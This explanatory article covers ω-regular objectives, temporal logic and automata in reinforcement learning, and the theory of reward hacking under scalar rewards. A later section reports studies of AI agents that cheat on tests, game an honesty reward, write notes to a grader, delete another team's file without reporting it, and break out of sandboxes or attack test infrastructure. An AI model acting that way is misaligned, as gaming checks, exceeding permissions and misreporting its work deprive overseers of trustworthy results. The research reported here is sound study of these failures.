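# ω-Regular Objectives in Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Hacking of Scalar Rewards

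## What are scalar rewards and ω-regular objectives?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Its designer has to define what counts as doing well, usually with a scalar reward, which is a single number the agent receives at each step. The agent learns to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. An ω-regular objective instead divides endless sequences of events into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and the agent learns to make an acceptable sequence as probable as it can. The Greek letter ω (omega) refers to the length of the sequences, which have a first event but no last one.

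A delivery robot in a small warehouse can illustrate both scalar rewards and ω-regular objectives. The floor is a grid five cells wide and three deep. The robot's base is at the left end of the bottom row, and the drop-off point is at the right end. The cell midway between them is unsafe because forklifts reverse through it. Orders arrive at random. The robot picks up a parcel whenever it passes through the base and unloads it at the drop-off point.

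### The environment and the policy

The standard model of such a setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. In the warehouse, a state records the robot's cell, whether it is carrying a parcel, and whether an order has just come in, which makes 15 × 2 × 2 = 60 states. The robot's actions are to move one cell north, south, east or west. A move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the wheels spin and the robot stays put. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

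A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies depend only on the current state and always choose the same action in it. In general, a policy may depend on the whole history and may choose at random. History can matter, for example, when a robot shuttles between the two ends of a corridor. The correct move in the middle cell depends on which end the robot visited last, and a state that records only its position doesn't include that information.

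### Adding up rewards

To turn a stream of rewards into one score, most algorithms use the discounted return. With rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, and a discount factor γ below 1, the return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The discount keeps the return finite, even over an infinite run. If no reward is larger than R in absolute value, the return cannot exceed R/(1 − γ).

Let the warehouse's designer pay 10 for a delivery, subtract 1 for entering the unsafe cell and pay nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The straight route from base to drop-off takes four moves and crosses the unsafe cell on the second. If the wheels grip throughout, its return up to the delivery is

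0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0 + 0.729 × 10 = 6.39.

The shortest safe route takes six moves, so the reward of 10 is multiplied by 0.9⁵ and the return is 5.90. An agent that maximises the return drives through the forklifts instead. With a penalty of 2, the return on the straight route drops to 5.49 and the agent takes the detour. But if a shelf blocks the cell above the unsafe one, the detour takes eight moves and its return is only 4.78. The agent then drives through the forklifts again, so whether the penalty keeps it away from them depends on the floor plan.

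Another way to score a run is the limit-average reward, the long-run mean reward per step. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with ω-Regular Objectives and Constraints*, define it as the expected value of

lim inf (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁)/n as n grows.

The running mean never settles on some runs, so the "lim inf" takes the lowest level to which it keeps returning. With the original penalty of 1 and no shelf, a robot that shuttles by the safe route earns 10 every twelve moves, a mean of 0.83. By the straight route it earns 10 − 2 = 8 every eight moves, a mean of 1, so this criterion also favors the straight route, despite the forklifts.

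Discounted and average reward differ most in how they treat time. Discounting favours the near term. At γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps ahead counts for about half a percent of its original value. The usual remedy is to push γ towards 1, but this makes learning slow and sometimes unstable. The limit average gives no weight to any finite opening stretch, so a disastrous first week does not lower the robot's score if it behaves well ever after. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, argue that averaging suits tasks with no natural end, such as monitoring or process control. However, the algorithms that learn from average rewards typically need an environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other.

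### Labels, traces and temporal logic

An ω-regular objective is defined using facts about states instead of numbers. A labelling function maps each state to the set of atomic propositions, or basic facts, that hold in it. Four propositions are enough for the warehouse: *base*, *unsafe*, *request* (an order has just come in) and *delivered* (the robot is on the drop-off cell with a parcel). As the robot moves, the labels of the states it passes through form an infinite sequence called the trace. If a safe trip begins with an order and no new order arrives on the way, the trace starts with {base, request}, followed by five empty sets and then {delivered}.

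Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the most common language for saying which traces are acceptable. It combines atomic propositions using the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (implies), and operators for time.

| Operator | Read as | Holds at the present step if | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| X φ | next | φ holds one step later | X base: the robot is at base at the next step |
| F φ | eventually | φ holds now or at some later step | F delivered: a delivery takes place sooner or later |
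| G φ | always | φ holds now and at every later step | G ¬unsafe: the robot never enters the unsafe cell |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that | ¬base U delivered: the robot stays away from base until it delivers |

*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) takes the operators X and U as basic and uses them to define the other two. F φ abbreviates "true U φ", and G φ abbreviates ¬F¬φ, which means there is no later step at which φ fails.

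The robot's task is then

G ¬unsafe ∧ G F base ∧ G(request → F delivered).

The first part requires that the robot never enter the unsafe cell. The second nests two operators to require that, at every step, the robot is at the base or will visit it later, so it must visit the base infinitely often. Reversing the operators to F G base would instead require the robot to eventually stay at the base forever. The third part requires a delivery at or after every request. It sets no deadline, and one delivery satisfies all earlier requests, so a designer who wants one parcel per order, or delivery within the hour, has to write a longer formula.

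Familiar reinforcement learning tasks have very short formulas in this notation. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) writes balancing a pole on a cart as G up, driving an underpowered car up a hill as F goal, and swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there as F G up. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) covers a task closer to engineering, controlling two traffic signals in steps of fifteen seconds. One requirement is that a signal that turns red stays red for at least three steps, long enough for a pedestrian to cross. With *s* for "the signal is green", the formula is G((s ∧ X¬s) → (XX¬s ∧ XXX¬s)). If the signal is green now and red at the next step, it must also be red at the two steps after that.

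### Automata that read for ever

A formula is convenient for people, but a learning algorithm needs something that can follow the trace step by step, such as a finite automaton. This is an abstract machine that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. An ordinary finite automaton reads a finite word and accepts it if the last state is a designated final state. An infinite trace has no last state, so a Büchi automaton instead accepts a trace if it can take certain marked transitions infinitely often while reading it.

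The automaton for "g infinitely often" has two states, *waiting* and *seen*, and starts in *waiting*. From each state, an arrow labelled g leads to *seen* and an arrow labelled "not g" leads to *waiting*. The two g arrows are marked. Let g be *base*. If the robot keeps shuttling forever, the automaton takes a marked arrow on every round trip and accepts the trace. If the robot visits the base three times and then parks at the drop-off, the automaton takes a marked arrow three times and then loops at *waiting* forever, so it rejects the trace.

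Vardi (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic*, draws the same automaton but marks the state *seen* instead of the arrows. The result is the same because every g arrow leads to that state. Marking arrows can reduce the number of states needed, though, and here one state with two loops would be enough.

Hahn and colleagues use an automaton of about the same size for a combination like the first two parts of the robot's task, G ¬unsafe ∧ G F base. Its states are *safe* and *trap*. The automaton stays in *safe* as long as the robot avoids the unsafe cell, and the loop it follows when the robot is at base is marked. The label *unsafe* sends it to *trap*, which has no marked arrows and no way out, so later visits to the base can't satisfy the objective. For the third part of the task, the automaton also has to record whether an order is open, because the warehouse's 60 states show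 an order only at the moment it arrives.

A set of infinite traces is ω-regular if some finite automaton on infinite words accepts exactly the traces in it. Büchi automata can recognize every ω-regular set only if they are allowed to be nondeterministic, meaning that a state may have several arrows for the same symbol. Such an automaton accepts a trace if at least one path for that trace passes the test. Learning algorithms often use other kinds of automata because of this nondeterminism. Every LTL formula defines an ω-regular set, but, as Vardi notes, LTL cannot express every ω-regular set.

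### The probability of passing

Once the policy is fixed, the MDP determines how probable each set of runs is. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that its run produces an acceptable trace:

P(satisfaction) = Pr(the trace of the run belongs to the ω-regular set).

The agent's problem is to find a policy that makes this number as large as possible, without knowing the transition probabilities in advance.

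Satisfying a specification with probability 1 is slightly weaker than satisfying it on every run. The robot's wheels could spin at every attempt to leave the base, and then it would never deliver anything. The chance of n failures in a row is 0.1ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so this run has probability zero and does not lower the policy's satisfaction probability. In an example from Sadigh and colleagues, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid may fail to move at any step. They note that no policy satisfies the specification on every run, although one satisfies it with probability 1.

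Small risks matter more when they recur. Suppose there is oil on the cell above the unsafe one, and each trip across it carries a 1% chance of sliding in among the forklifts. The robot has a 37% chance of avoiding a slide for a hundred trips and about a 0.004% chance for a thousand. Over an endless run the chance falls to 0, so the policy's satisfaction probability is 0. A policy that takes the top row, out of reach of the oil, has satisfaction probability 1. The discounted return barely reflects this difference in risk, because a 1% chance of losing 1 point lowers the expected return by at most 0.01 per trip, and the shorter route brings the delivery reward sooner.

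In Yang and colleagues' formulation, both kinds of objective assign a number to every infinite run, and the agent maximises the expected value of that number. With rewards, the number is the discounted sum. With an LTL formula, it is 1 if the trace satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that the formula is satisfied. Because rewards are added up along the run, a large gain at one point can offset a loss at another. This can't happen with an ω-regular objective, which the trace as a whole either satisfies or violates.

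Hahn and colleagues illustrate the contrast with two policies. The first never violates the specification and takes an accepting transition, the automaton's sign of progress, every ten steps. With probability 0.5, the second takes an accepting transition at every step; otherwise it never takes one. If each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, the first policy earns 0.1 per step on average and the second earns 0.5. Their probabilities of satisfying the specification are 1 and 0.5, so the second policy has the higher average reward even though the first is better under the ω-regular objective.

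That preference is very likely right for a patrol robot or a signal controller, but not for every task. A robot that returns to base every twelve steps and one that returns every twelve million satisfy G F base equally well. Where the designer cares about parcels per hour or energy used, a sum of rewards is the more natural measure. Kazemi and colleagues combine the two. For a certain class of specifications, their agent first maximises the satisfaction probability, then picks the policy with the highest average reward among those that achieve that maximum.

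### From program verification to learning

Temporal logic came to computing from philosophy, where Arthur Prior had developed logics of tense in the 1950s. Pnueli brought it into computer science with *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977). Earlier work on program correctness mostly dealt with whether programs that take an input, compute and stop give the right output. An operating system is meant to keep running, so its correctness depends on how it continues to respond. Pnueli singled out two kinds of requirement, that a condition always holds and that one event is eventually followed by another. He wrote them with the operators G ("always") and F ("eventually"); "next" and "until" were added to the logic later. The third part of the robot's task has the form of his G(p → F q), which for an operating system means that it eventually grants every request. His definition of a system also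 covered programs that control robots, although all his examples were ordinary software.

In 1960, Büchi showed how to turn formulas of a logic more powerful than linear temporal logic (LTL) into automata on infinite words, but the automata could grow beyond any practical size. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)* (Vardi and Wolper, 1986) builds on the fact that for any temporal formula there is an automaton that accepts exactly the computations satisfying it. For an LTL formula of length n, the automaton has at most about 2 to the power of some multiple of n states, which is large but often manageable. To verify a program, a tool builds the automaton for the negation of the specification and runs it in step with the program. If the combination has no accepting run, the program cannot violate the specification. Vardi and Wolper extended the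 method to probabilistic programs, and the hardware industry later built temporal logic into its standard specification languages.

Verification of this kind starts from a known model, which reinforcement learning does not have. Researchers began to combine the two fields around 2014. Sadigh and colleagues, who were among the first, translated an LTL formula into an automaton, ran it alongside an MDP with unknown probabilities, and derived positive and negative rewards from the automaton's acceptance condition, so that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn a policy. In their example, a robot on a grid had to visit regions A and B infinitely often and never enter region C, which in LTL is G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G ¬C. Hahn and colleagues later found cases in which this method favours the wrong policy, and proposed a different method.

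The learning algorithms take reward as input, so a reward is still needed in the end, but an automatic procedure derives it from a specification instead of a designer tuning it by hand. Yang and colleagues say that LTL attracted attention in reinforcement learning because such tuning, which they call reward engineering, is laborious. Wagner and colleagues add a second reason, that agents trained on scalar rewards are prone to reward hacking, which means collecting a high reward without doing the task their designers had in mind.

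## Why do scalar rewards invite reward hacking?

For many tasks, the most faithful reward is 1 for success and 0 for everything else. But an agent that starts out acting at random may go thousands of attempts without receiving the 1, and until then it has nothing to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues describe how designers usually replace this sparse reward with a dense one, which gives rewards along the way, and tune it by trial and error. The agent then maximises a proxy for the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants. Reward hacking can occur when the proxy and the true reward differ.

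### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the expected true return of a policy π and J′(π) for its expected proxy return. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π₁ and π₂ with

J′(π₁) < J′(π₂) and J(π₁) > J(π₂),

so that switching from π₁ to π₂ raises the proxy return and lowers the true one. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. The definition ignores how the agent learns. Skalse and colleagues chose this because nobody can predict well which policies a training run will pass through, so they ask whether any improvement on the proxy could make things worse.

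Some pairs are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so no switch can raise it. Equivalent rewards put all policies in the same order. The main theorem is that there are no other cases when the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning any rule that chooses actions at random with probabilities that depend on the current state. Take any MDP with finitely many states and actions in which every state is reachable. If two rewards are unhackable on the set of all such policies, and neither is trivial, then they are equivalent. (The paper's abstract has a stronger version, in which one of the two rewards must be constant. That leaves out the equivalent pairs.)

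A one-step version of the warehouse example shows why. The robot picks one of three plans, and the proxy reward penalizes driving through the forklifts too lightly.

| Plan | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Take the safe route | 10 | 10 |
| Take the straight route | 4 | 9 |
| Stay at base | 0 | 0 |

The plans rank in the same order in both columns, so the proxy is harmless as long as the robot settles on a single plan. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin to choose between the safe route and staying at base, its expected return is 5 in both columns. Switching from the coin toss to the straight route then raises the proxy return from 5 to 9 but lowers the true return from 5 to 4. The same reversal occurs with any coin that picks the safe route with a probability between 0.4 and 0.9. Ruling it out requires changing the proxy's 9 to a 4, which makes the two rewards identical.

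The general proof relies on the fact that a return is a weighted sum. Let F(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action a in state s. Then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. The return is therefore linear in these visit counts. The visit counts of all stochastic policies fill a region with some volume, with room to move a little in every direction. Two linear functions on such a region either order all its points identically or disagree along some direction, where one rises while the other falls. One complication is that a coin toss between two plans is not always a policy of the permitted kind. In a corridor, a robot that mixes "always go left" with "always go right" at every step wanders back and forth, which is very different from picking a direction once and keeping to it. Skalse and colleagues prove a separate lemma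 to show that the visit counts have the required volume anyway.

The same result holds even if we consider only good policies, on the grounds that training should end up near the best proxy return. It holds for the set of policies within any fixed distance ε > 0 of the best return, because that set still has volume. For the same reason, it holds for the set of nearly deterministic policies, which in every state choose some action with probability at least δ, for any δ below 1.

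The result changes when the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, for example those that always take the same action in the same state. If at least two of these policies differ in their visit counts, then for every reward there is another that forms an unhackable pair with it and is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues find this second reward by gradually changing the true reward into one that reverses the order of two policies. An intermediate reward ties the two policies, which does not count as reversing their order.

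Their cleaning robot example shows that whether a proxy is hackable can depend on small details of the rewards. The robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding off the rooms' values makes a proxy hackable in some cases but not others. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, although the kitchen alone is worth more (3 against 2.5).

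Even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen becomes hackable once the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten has a lower proxy reward, 0.9, but a higher true reward, 1.9.

These results concern guarantees, and a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. The definition also counts reversals that would not worry a designer, such as a very good but complicated behaviour getting little proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, and they suggest that later work should weight reversals by how likely training is to encounter them. They also cite some evidence that worrying reversals occur. Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for nine settings and observed hacking in five. In some experiments,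 the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so good early results do not prove that a proxy is sound.

### Measuring hacking against a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider unhackability too strict a standard because almost no realistic proxy meets it. They also want a definition that separates plausible proxies from absurd ones. An agent that maximises the negative of the true reward will do terribly, but no one would call that hacking, since the negated reward was never a reasonable proxy.

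One definition of reward hacking starts from a base policy, an existing way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

In one of their simulators, a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The optimised cars instead block the on-ramps, which human drivers hardly ever do. Highway traffic then flows freely and average speed rises, but the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely, so higher speeds no longer go with shorter commutes.

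If the base policy in the warehouse always takes the detour, it never enters the unsafe cell, so even a proxy with no forklift penalty correlates perfectly with the true reward. We therefore can't use the correlation to tell whether a proxy accounts for forklifts.

The definition supports a particular remedy, which is to penalise the agent for straying from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

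true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, each measured in standard deviations of its own reward. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies depart from those of the base policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the true return must have improved. The bound covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits, so it does not cover the straight route in the warehouse.

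Developers who train chatbots on human preferences already use a related penalty, which usually compares the probabilities of individual actions using the KL divergence. In long tasks, however, small changes in action can add up to a large change in outcome. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step ended with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. A penalty on the change in visited states applies directly to such shifts.

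Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
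| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did worse than the base policy in all five environments, and about 25 times worse in traffic. With the χ² penalty, the agent beat the base policy in all five. (For the chatbot, penalties on visits and on actions are the same.) The agent achieved more than four fifths of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose control, but only about a tenth in the pandemic simulator.

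These are also best-case figures, because the table reports results for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who could measure the true reward would not need a proxy. The chatbot row has no last entry because its "true" reward was a larger learned reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that an agent could hack that too if it optimised hard enough.

### Repeatable credit, bad exchange rates and fooled measurements

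The theorems show that proxies and true rewards come apart without describing how it happens. Three mechanisms account for most of the familiar cases.

One cause is partial credit that the agent can collect repeatedly. The standard example dates from 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, the company had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly. It crashed into things, caught fire and went the wrong way, yet Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) puts its score about 20% above human players' scores.

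Circling can earn the boat more reward than finishing. With a discount factor of 0.99, a loop that hits one target every ten steps is worth about 10.5 targets in total, even with later hits discounted. The reward for finishing comes only once, so it would have to be worth more than 10.5 targets to make finishing the better choice, even if the boat could collect it immediately. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, which is given for steps towards a goal, and notes that such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward adds to the total for each gain in some measure of progress and subtracts the same amount for each equal loss. Ignoring the discount, a boat that returns to where it started would therefore gain no reward overall.

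Some broader evidence suggests that dense rewards matter. In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) studied 15,247 training episodes across 15 environments and five learning algorithms. They report that hacking rates depend on how often the agent receives a reward and how well that reward matches the true objective. But experts labelled only 2,156 episodes. The rest counted as hacking if three of the study's own six detectors agreed. The researchers acknowledge this circularity, which makes the study weaker evidence than its size suggests.

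A reward that adds up several concerns can also invite hacking if its weights are wrong, because the weights fix how much of one concern the agent will give up for another. In the diabetes simulator, the true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy puts more weight on the cost of insulin. The agent saved money on insulin, and its true score was about eight times as bad as the base policy's. The warehouse robot had the same problem with its forklift penalty, and doubling the penalty helped only on some floor plans.

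Hard constraints prevent an agent from accepting the harms they cover in exchange for more reward. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that someone still has to specify the constraints, so part of the difficulty shifts from specifying the reward to specifying the constraints.

The remaining mechanism is a measurement that the agent can satisfy without doing the task. In the tomato environment, a robot has to water plants, and the proxy reward depends on how many plants look watered. If the robot stands in a sprinkler, all of them look watered to it. Agents that optimised the proxy stood in the sprinkler, and their true reward fell to 2.35, less than half that of the base policy. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but fooled the reward model by placing itself between the object and the camera. The US standards agency NIST has found a version of this in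 tests of AI agents, which it calls solution contamination. The agent solves a task by looking up information that it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates.

Repeatable credit and bad exchange rates both depend on adding up rewards. Fooling a measurement does not, so an agent can also do it to get through a pass/fail check. ω-regular objectives are exposed to this problem too, because their labels also depend on measurements.

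### Reward hacking in current AI models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to write code, operate software and carry out long tasks. Reward hacking occurs both when the reward is a graded score, often from another model acting as a judge, and when it is a pass/fail check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

The broadest recent comparison of models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan. It measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant runs five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rest of the range, up to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.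 In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

Individual scores are imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. That uncertainty is small compared with the gap between the best and worst models. A more important limitation here is that Gray Swan tests models after training. Its definition of cheating also includes crossing boundaries, as the agent with the build files did. The tracker therefore measures a tendency to cheat, and its results can't show which reward, if any, caused that tendency.

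Other work links reward hacking to how models are trained. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, hacked substantially more often than its sibling model DeepSeek-V3 on identical tasks. Other differences between the two models could contribute to this gap, but laboratories have also observed reward hacking during training.

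The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also kept gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking and broken tasks.

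The notes to the reviewer resemble what OpenAI calls reward-seeking, in which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. The boat agent had no such representation and repeated actions that had been rewarded. A reward-seeking model may carry its strategy over to a new task with a new grader.

Anthropic then tested the effect of leaving the faulty environments in training. It trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulated scenarios, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside infrastructure and tampered with its own reward function. The same model before this training did not go as far, nor did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment deliberately concentrated the faulty environments, so it shows what reward hacking can lead to but not how common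 such behaviour is.

Anthropic does not describe how the honesty reward worked, but it behaved like a graded score because adding more caveats kept raising the reward. Story writing provides a clearer example, with a model's own judgement of its stories as the reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that models trained this way inserted stray non-English symbols into their stories, and that repetition rose from 11.51 to 13.58 on a standard measure. Repetition fell to 7.52 with a revised method that compared stories in pairs and changed the grading criteria over time, so the design of a graded reward affects how the model behaves.

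Pass/fail checks have led to at least as much reward hacking. In the training environment of *Countdown-Code* (2026), models could override the program that verified their answers. When three Qwen models trained there were given a different set of programming problems, between 5% and 40% of their solutions that passed the visible tests looked like exploits. The models wrote the expected answers directly into the code instead of overriding the verifier, so they had learned something more general than a single trick. Reinforcement learning increased this behavior in all three models.

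*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated if it had been accepted, and 34% still did if an AI reviewer had rejected it. On a new task with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

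The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found cheating in pass/fail cybersecurity tests, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of characters, the flag, by breaking into a simulated system under stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to get the flag by forbidden means, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the test software. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others. When a configuration error made one test impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own infrastructure.

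An automated monitor detected these attempts and may have missed some, so AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. Asking the models was not a reliable substitute for the monitor, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. As with Gray Swan's results, the flag was a test and not a training reward. But the results show that an agent can cheat even on a check with only two outcomes if it can pass in a way the designer didn't intend.

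### A bad choice of reward, or no reward to choose

The boat agent's reward was badly chosen. A reward for finishing the race quickly would have expressed the task, even if it had been harder to learn from. Skalse and colleagues' definition compares the proxy with a true reward of this kind, so it assumes that one exists.

Other tasks may have no suitable reward of the usual form, a number that depends only on the current state and action. Skalse and colleagues examined an MDP with two states and two actions, which has four policies that always take the same action in the same state. Those four policies can be ordered from worst to best in 24 ways, but only 12 of the orders correspond to any reward of this form, so a designer who wants one of the others cannot get it by choosing the numbers more carefully.

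## What can a scalar reward not express?

The usual form of reward, called a Markov reward, depends only on the current transition (state, action and next state). Some tasks cannot be expressed with a Markov reward, even if the designer knows every transition probability. This limit is not confined to Skalse and colleagues' two-state example, where Markov rewards can express only half of the 24 orders.

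### Visiting a petrol station exactly once

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, give a very small example. A self-driving car should visit a petrol station exactly once, to save time and fuel. There are two states, the road and the station. On the road, the car can either stay there or turn off to the station, and from the station it comes back to the road. Nothing is random. With p for "arrives at the station", the task in LTL is

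¬p U (p ∧ X G ¬p),

so there is a first visit and none after it.

Suppose some Markov reward captured this task, so that every policy with the highest limit-average reward visited the station exactly once. Let c be the reward for one step of staying on the road, and d the total reward for the two steps to the station and back. After n steps, a car that has made one trip has a mean reward of

((n − 2)c + d)/n,

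which approaches c as n grows. However large d is, a single trip has no effect on the long-run mean. A car that never leaves the road earns c at every step, so its mean is also c. If the car that makes one trip is optimal, then so is the car that makes none, although it fails the task. So no such reward exists.

Discounting would let the trip affect the return, but a Markov reward still can't make memory necessary. As Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, a Markov reward always has a stationary policy, one that looks only at the current state, that maximises its discounted return. The car needs memory to do the task because the road looks the same before and after the trip. A stationary car that never turns off makes no visits, and one that turns off with any positive probability makes infinitely many visits with probability 1.

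The natural fix is to let the reward depend on the past. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this. A reward machine is a finite automaton with a set of states U, a starting state u₀, an update function δᵤ and a reward function δᵣ. Whenever the agent makes a transition, δᵤ picks the machine's next state from its current state and the transition, and δᵣ determines the reward. The machine's input is the label of each transition in Toro Icarte and colleagues' version and the transition itself in Le and colleagues' version.

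The car needs a machine with three states: no visits, one visit, and more than one visit. The reward is 1 at every step spent in the "one visit" state and 0 otherwise, so the limit-average reward is 1 if the car visits exactly once and 0 if it never visits or visits more than once. The agent has to choose its actions based on the combined state of the car and the machine. The reward is then Markov again, because it depends only on this combined state, and standard learning algorithms apply.

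Any Markov reward is a reward machine with one state. A machine with more states can distinguish one visit from several, but its memory is finite, so it can't keep an unlimited count. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) adds that an ordinary reward machine outputs fixed numbers and therefore can't represent a noisy reward.

### Three ways to state a task

Le and colleagues require only that the reward's best policies do the task. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, consider three more demanding ways to specify a task. The designer can name a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be optimal while every other policy is worse. The designer can also give an ordering of policies, with some great, some good and some to avoid, or an ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which can capture instructions such as "reach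 the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that, the halfway point within twenty". For each of the three, Abel and colleagues prove that there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses.

Their main example has two states and two actions, which we can picture as rooms and lamps. A robot alternates between rooms A and B, starting in A, and in each room it switches on either a red lamp or a blue one. The designer wants the two rooms to have different colours, in either order. The acceptable policies are therefore red-blue and blue-red, and the unacceptable ones are red-red and blue-blue.

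The robot visits the rooms in the same pattern whatever it does, so each policy's return is a sum of two parts, one that depends only on the lamp in A and one that depends only on the lamp in B. Hence

J(red-blue) + J(blue-red) = J(red-red) + J(blue-blue),

since both sides add up the same four parts. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can separate them, even if the designer lets the two acceptable policies have different returns.

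Skalse and Abate give the general rule that a set of stationary policies can be exactly the optimal policies of some Markov reward only if it consists of all policies that keep to a fixed list of permitted actions in each state. If red and blue are both permitted in both rooms, red-red must be optimal too. No Markov reward can therefore express "always move in the same direction" on a grid or make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

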